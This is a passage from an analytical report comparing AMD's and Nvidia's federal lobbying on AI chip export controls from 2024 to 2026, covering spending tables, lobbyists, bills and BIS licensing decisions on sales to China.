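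The industry's strongest answer is that a lead gained this way may not last, and that the controls covered some chips that posed little danger. SIA pointed out that a chip with a performance score below 4,800 was exempt from the rule if its maker did not design or market it for data centres. It saw no security reason to treat an equally powerful data-centre chip so much more strictly because of its density. BIS had added the density test to stop buyers from combining small chips, so the disagreement is partly about how well such combinations work. The disagreement matters most for chips that a company has deliberately weakened, such as the MI309.

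The argument over the Gulf depended on whether buyers there had another supplier. The associations thought restrictions would drive those buyers to China. Officials could answer that the licences gave Washington leverage, since leading officials and companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia had promised to keep Chinese supply chains separate or drop Chinese technology entirely if the United States asked. That leverage was probably real in early 2024, because Huawei was still developing its own accelerators, and Lee and Hawkins reported that Tencent and Baidu, two of China's largest technology companies, were counting on stockpiled Nvidia chips for another year or two.

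## AMD and Nvidia compared, in 2024 and since

Nvidia, AMD's much larger rival in AI accelerators, spent $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics. AMD reported nearly as much, $590,000, for the first three months of 2025 alone. AMD's 2024 total is unconfirmed but was almost certainly higher than Nvidia's. Its in-house lobbying spending averaged roughly $1.2 million a year from 2003 through 2024, based on Legis1's count.

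### How Nvidia lobbied in 2024

Nvidia seems to have lobbied only through hired firms in 2024. Its current in-house registration took effect on March 31, 2025, so it probably filed no in-house report for 2024. If so, the $640,000 is the sum of the firms' fees.

Two firms each charging $80,000 a quarter would account for the whole amount. Tiber Creek Group had lobbied for Nvidia since October 2022 and the Nickles Group since June 2023. Congress.wiki, a website that summarises lobbying reports, shows $320,000 for Nickles over four quarterly reports, an average of $80,000 a quarter. Those reports may date from 2025, since the summary mentions chip security laws.

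The half-year figures also suggest that fees were steady in 2024. Minkin reports in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes, Big Tech's Lobbying*, another Issue One analysis, that Nvidia spent 388 percent more in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. Nvidia's two reports for the first half of 2025 total $1.56 million, which puts the first half of 2024 at about $320,000, or half that year's total. How much each firm charged in each quarter of 2024 is unconfirmed.

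If Nvidia had no lobbyists of its own in 2024, its reported total left out staff time, travel and trade association dues, all of which AMD had to include. Nvidia probably spent more than AMD on outside lobbying firms, at $160,000 a quarter against the $60,000 that AMD's long-standing firm usually charged. Issue One calculates that Nvidia's spending rose nearly eightfold in 2025, but this overstates the growth because some of the increase came from costs that Nvidia had not previously had to report.

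ProPublica lists four outside lobbyists for Nvidia in reports that seem to run from late 2022 to early 2024. Their firm was probably Tiber Creek, because the dates match. It registered to lobby on international trade and national security, and two of its four lobbyists had worked for Senator Amy Klobuchar. It contacted the House, the Commerce Department and Commerce's telecommunications agency, among others. AMD's outside firm also lobbied Congress and Commerce, but its entries mostly concerned the CHIPS Act and tax.

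In its in-house lobbying disclosures for early 2025, AMD wrote only "export control rule changes" under trade. Nvidia cited the Export Control Reform Act, the export regulations and "Interim Final Rule (IFR) 00636" in its own disclosures for that period, according to Quiver Quantitative. That number matches the Federal Register document for the AI diffusion rule, so readers can tell which rule Nvidia meant.

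### Lobbying and revenue

Nvidia's revenue was about $130.5 billion in the fiscal year from February 2024 through January 2025, judging by the growth figures on Equibles, a financial data site. Its lobbying spending was about $4.90 per $1 million of revenue. AMD had revenue of $25.8 billion in 2024 and would have matched that ratio by spending $127,000. If its outside firm charged $60,000 a quarter all year, the firm's fees alone came to about $9.30 per $1 million.

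The gap was much wider once both companies were filing in-house reports. AMD (2026) reports revenue of $7.7 billion for the second quarter of 2025, so its lobbying that quarter cost about $143 per $1 million of revenue. Nvidia's cost about $13, using its revenue for May to July. The ratio partly reflects size, since a Washington office costs much the same whether a company sells $8 billion of chips a quarter or $47 billion, so it isn't a good measure of how much each company cared about export rules.

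The totals also don't capture what chief executives do. If a chief executive earns a salary of $1.5 million for 2,000 hours of work a year, or $750 an hour, a ten-hour trip to see the president would cost $7,500 in salary. A $2,500 plane ticket would bring the cost to $10,000, the smallest increment on a form that rounds to the nearest $10,000. In 2024, such a trip by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, might not have counted at all, because a company with no registered lobbyists files no report.

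These meetings became more important under President Trump. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes an industry strategy that includes record spending, visits to the White House and flattery of the president. Lisa Su attended a White House dinner for technology executives in September 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project. In March 2026 she joined Trump's council of science advisers, after serving on Biden's.

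### Spending since the start of 2025

AMD's spending almost tripled during 2025. Its quarterly reports add up to about $4.86 million for the year, close to Nvidia's $4.95 million. The table lists both companies' in-house totals alongside the main decisions on chip exports to China.

| Quarter | AMD | Nvidia | Decisions on exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $590,000 | $940,000 | No major change |
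| Q2 2025 | about $1.1 million | $620,000 | April: licence requirement for AMD's MI308 and Nvidia's H20 |
| Q3 2025 | about $1.5 million | $1.9 million | July: US agrees to consider licences; August: 15 percent arrangement |
| Q4 2025 | $1.67 million | about $1.49 million | December: approvals begin for more powerful chips |
| Q1 2026 | $990,000 | $1.29 million | January: case-by-case review |
| Q2 2026 | Unconfirmed | $1.25 million | Approvals continue through May |

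The figures for the second and third quarters of 2025 come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*. Nvidia's fourth-quarter figure is its yearly total minus the first three quarters. Quiver Quantitative reported AMD's $990,000, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* gives Nvidia's most recent confirmed figure. Reports for the third quarter of 2026 were due in October, but neither company's amount is confirmed.

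The two columns are not strictly comparable. AMD (2026) used Method A for the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia (2026) used Method C for the first quarter of 2026. Method C includes some lobbying that Method A leaves out but covers fewer executive branch officials, so Nvidia's figures could be too high or too low compared with AMD's.

The Revolving Door Project puts AMD's lobbying since the start of 2025 at $8.72 million, while AMD's own reports total $5.85 million through March 2026. The group last updated its profile in or after July 2026, so its figure may include the second quarter of that year. That quarter would account for the gap only if AMD spent about $2.9 million in it, over 70 percent more than in its highest known quarter. The group more likely counted outside firms' fees twice by adding them to AMD totals that already included them. If AMD spent $1 million in the second quarter,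 the double-counted fees would come to about $1.9 million, or $310,000 a quarter, which is plausible given how many firms AMD had hired.

### AMD's new lobbyists and firms

AMD had three in-house lobbyists in early 2025 and five a year later. Grant Gardner and Sarah Badawi stayed throughout. Timothy Keating was new in early 2025 but was no longer listed by the end of the year, when Robert Hoffman joined. AMD's report for the first quarter of 2026 adds Molly Abboud, a former aide to Senator Deb Fischer, and Daniel Ricchetti, who had worked at the State Department and for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

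Nvidia also had five in-house lobbyists in early 2026, most with more senior government experience. Stewart Barber had worked for the US Trade Representative and the White House. Zachary Isakowitz had been legislative director for Michael McCaul, a former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls.

AMD hired several firms as well:

- Ballard Partners lobbied the State Department on domestic manufacturing. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Pam Bondi, a former attorney general, both worked there before joining the administration. Legis1 lists a $280,000 contract but doesn't say what period it covers.
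- Cornerstone Government Affairs began work in August 2025. Cornerstone Government Affairs (2026) reported $80,000 for the first quarter of 2026 and named five lobbyists, including former aides to Vice President Mike Pence and Senator Patty Murray. It contacted Congress and the Commerce Department about chip design and AI.
- Venture Government Strategies registered for AMD in February 2026. Its subjects, as Congress.wiki describes them, are AI, energy appropriations and the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that applies AI to scientific research.
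- J.Sullivan Advocacy had a $90,000 contract, according to Legis1.

Nvidia expanded in the same way. Legis1 reports that Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck assigned ten lobbyists to the company, including Nadeam Elshami, a former chief of staff to the House Democratic leader. Nvidia is also a client of BGR Government Affairs, another lobbying firm. Nvidia's own totals should already include what it pays these firms.

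AMD's list of agencies also grew. By the end of 2025 it named BIS specifically, along with the Defense and Justice departments, which had not been on its list in early 2025. Its next report lists the same agencies under science and trade, including the FBI and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is an unlikely agency to lobby on chip exports and may be listed by mistake, since filers corrected their lists of agencies more often than any other part of the form after GAO's audit.

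### The bills AMD named

By the third quarter of 2025, AMD had reported lobbying on the Chip Security Act, a bill on verifying the location of exported chips. By the fourth quarter it had added the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority. Nvidia publicly opposed the GAIN AI Act, and Congress left the act out of the defence bill it passed in December 2025.

In early 2026 AMD added the AI OVERWATCH Act to the bills in its lobbying reports. The act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026. Nvidia still listed it and the Chip Security Act as bills in a report filed that July, and neither is known to have become law by December 2026.

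Nvidia also named the Remote Access Security Act, but AMD did not. Neither company gave its position on any of these bills in its reports.

AMD had dropped its separate tax entry by the end of 2025. Congress had restored the immediate deduction of domestic research costs that July. AMD had wanted the change, but research-heavy companies in many other industries had too, so little of the credit belongs to AMD's own lobbying.

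### Export decisions from April 2025

AMD designed the MI308 accelerator to be weak enough to sell in China under the 2023 rules, after officials objected to its earlier MI309. In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the MI308 anyway, and did the same to Nvidia's H20. AMD warned investors that the decision could cost it up to $800 million, mainly in unsold stock, and it made an operating loss of $134 million in the second quarter.

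In July both companies said the government would move their licence applications forward. In August AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales to China as a condition of getting the licences.

In January 2026, BIS moved more powerful accelerators, such as AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that the sales would not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyers had screening procedures and that the chips had passed independent testing in the United States.

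According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved about a quarter of them between December 2025 and May 2026. The figures come from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. AMD received four licences for 75,000 chips each. The buyers were DiDi, Kuaishou and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. EconoTimes names Nvidia licences for 272,000 chips, slightly fewer than AMD's 300,000, but does not say which company was licensed to sell the remaining 307,000 or so.

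Approval did not guarantee a sale. BIS marked the transactions "Approved, not shipped" in tables dated May 11, 2026, and Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Beijing was also limiting imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent needed Chinese permission and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

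The approvals were controversial in Washington. All four Chinese companies the committee highlighted were on a Pentagon list of alleged military-backed companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

By then BIS had tightened the rules again, announcing new restrictions on supplying third-party data centres on November 16, 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as an attempt to stop American companies from getting around the controls through deals with data centres in other countries. Exporters and data centres must check whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls a customer, even indirectly. The rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS issued it without first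 asking for public comment.

### Did lobbying change the policy?

Issue One says technology companies' spending "paid off" and that Nvidia "landed several major policy wins". The sequence of events partly supports this. AMD and Nvidia spent nearly $10 million between them in 2025, and by January 2026 they could seek licences for much better chips than the ones they had lost permission to sell in April 2025. The GAIN AI Act is probably the clearest case, because Nvidia openly opposed the bill and Congress then dropped it in December.

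The quarterly figures fit the claim less well. Nvidia cut its spending by a third in the quarter before the July reversal and tripled it afterwards. AMD's spending nearly doubled before July, but in the same quarter it lost the right to sell the MI308 freely. Companies lobby more when the government threatens their sales, so higher spending can result from policy changes as well as cause them.

AMD and Nvidia received much the same treatment at each stage, despite their different lobbying teams. The government restricted AMD's MI308 along with Nvidia's H20, and later relaxed the rules for AMD's MI325X along with Nvidia's H200. This suggests it was making decisions about the whole class of chips. Nvidia may have won the looser rules and AMD benefited without much effort, but AMD's lobbying reports cannot show which company, if either, was responsible.

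Trade bargaining is at least as good an explanation for the July reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly linked it to talks with China over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. The 15 percent payment also gave the government a financial reason to allow sales, and it's hard to believe that AMD's lobbyists asked for it. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, explained the January change by saying that controls should "evolve with changes in technology". That is plausible too, since both companies had newer accelerators by then, but an agency would probably give a technical reason whatever had persuaded it.

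The US tightened AI chip export restrictions in November 2026 after almost two years of high lobbying spending, which counts against any simple link between money and results. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over foreign chip sales. Lobbying may have strengthened one side of that dispute without settling it. Concern about smuggling added pressure for tighter controls. Johnson notes that US policymakers were scrutinising Megaspeed, a Chinese company involved in reported deals for $12 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

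Access to the president may have mattered more than the reported spending. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* suggests that super PACs and donations to projects such as Trump's ballroom may achieve more than traditional lobbying, because the White House has largely dictated AI policy. Huang met Trump days before the July 2025 reversal. He resigned from Nvidia on November 11, 2026, and BIS announced its new restrictions five days later. His departure probably did not cause them, because the rule is 132 pages long and officials must have begun writing it well before he left.
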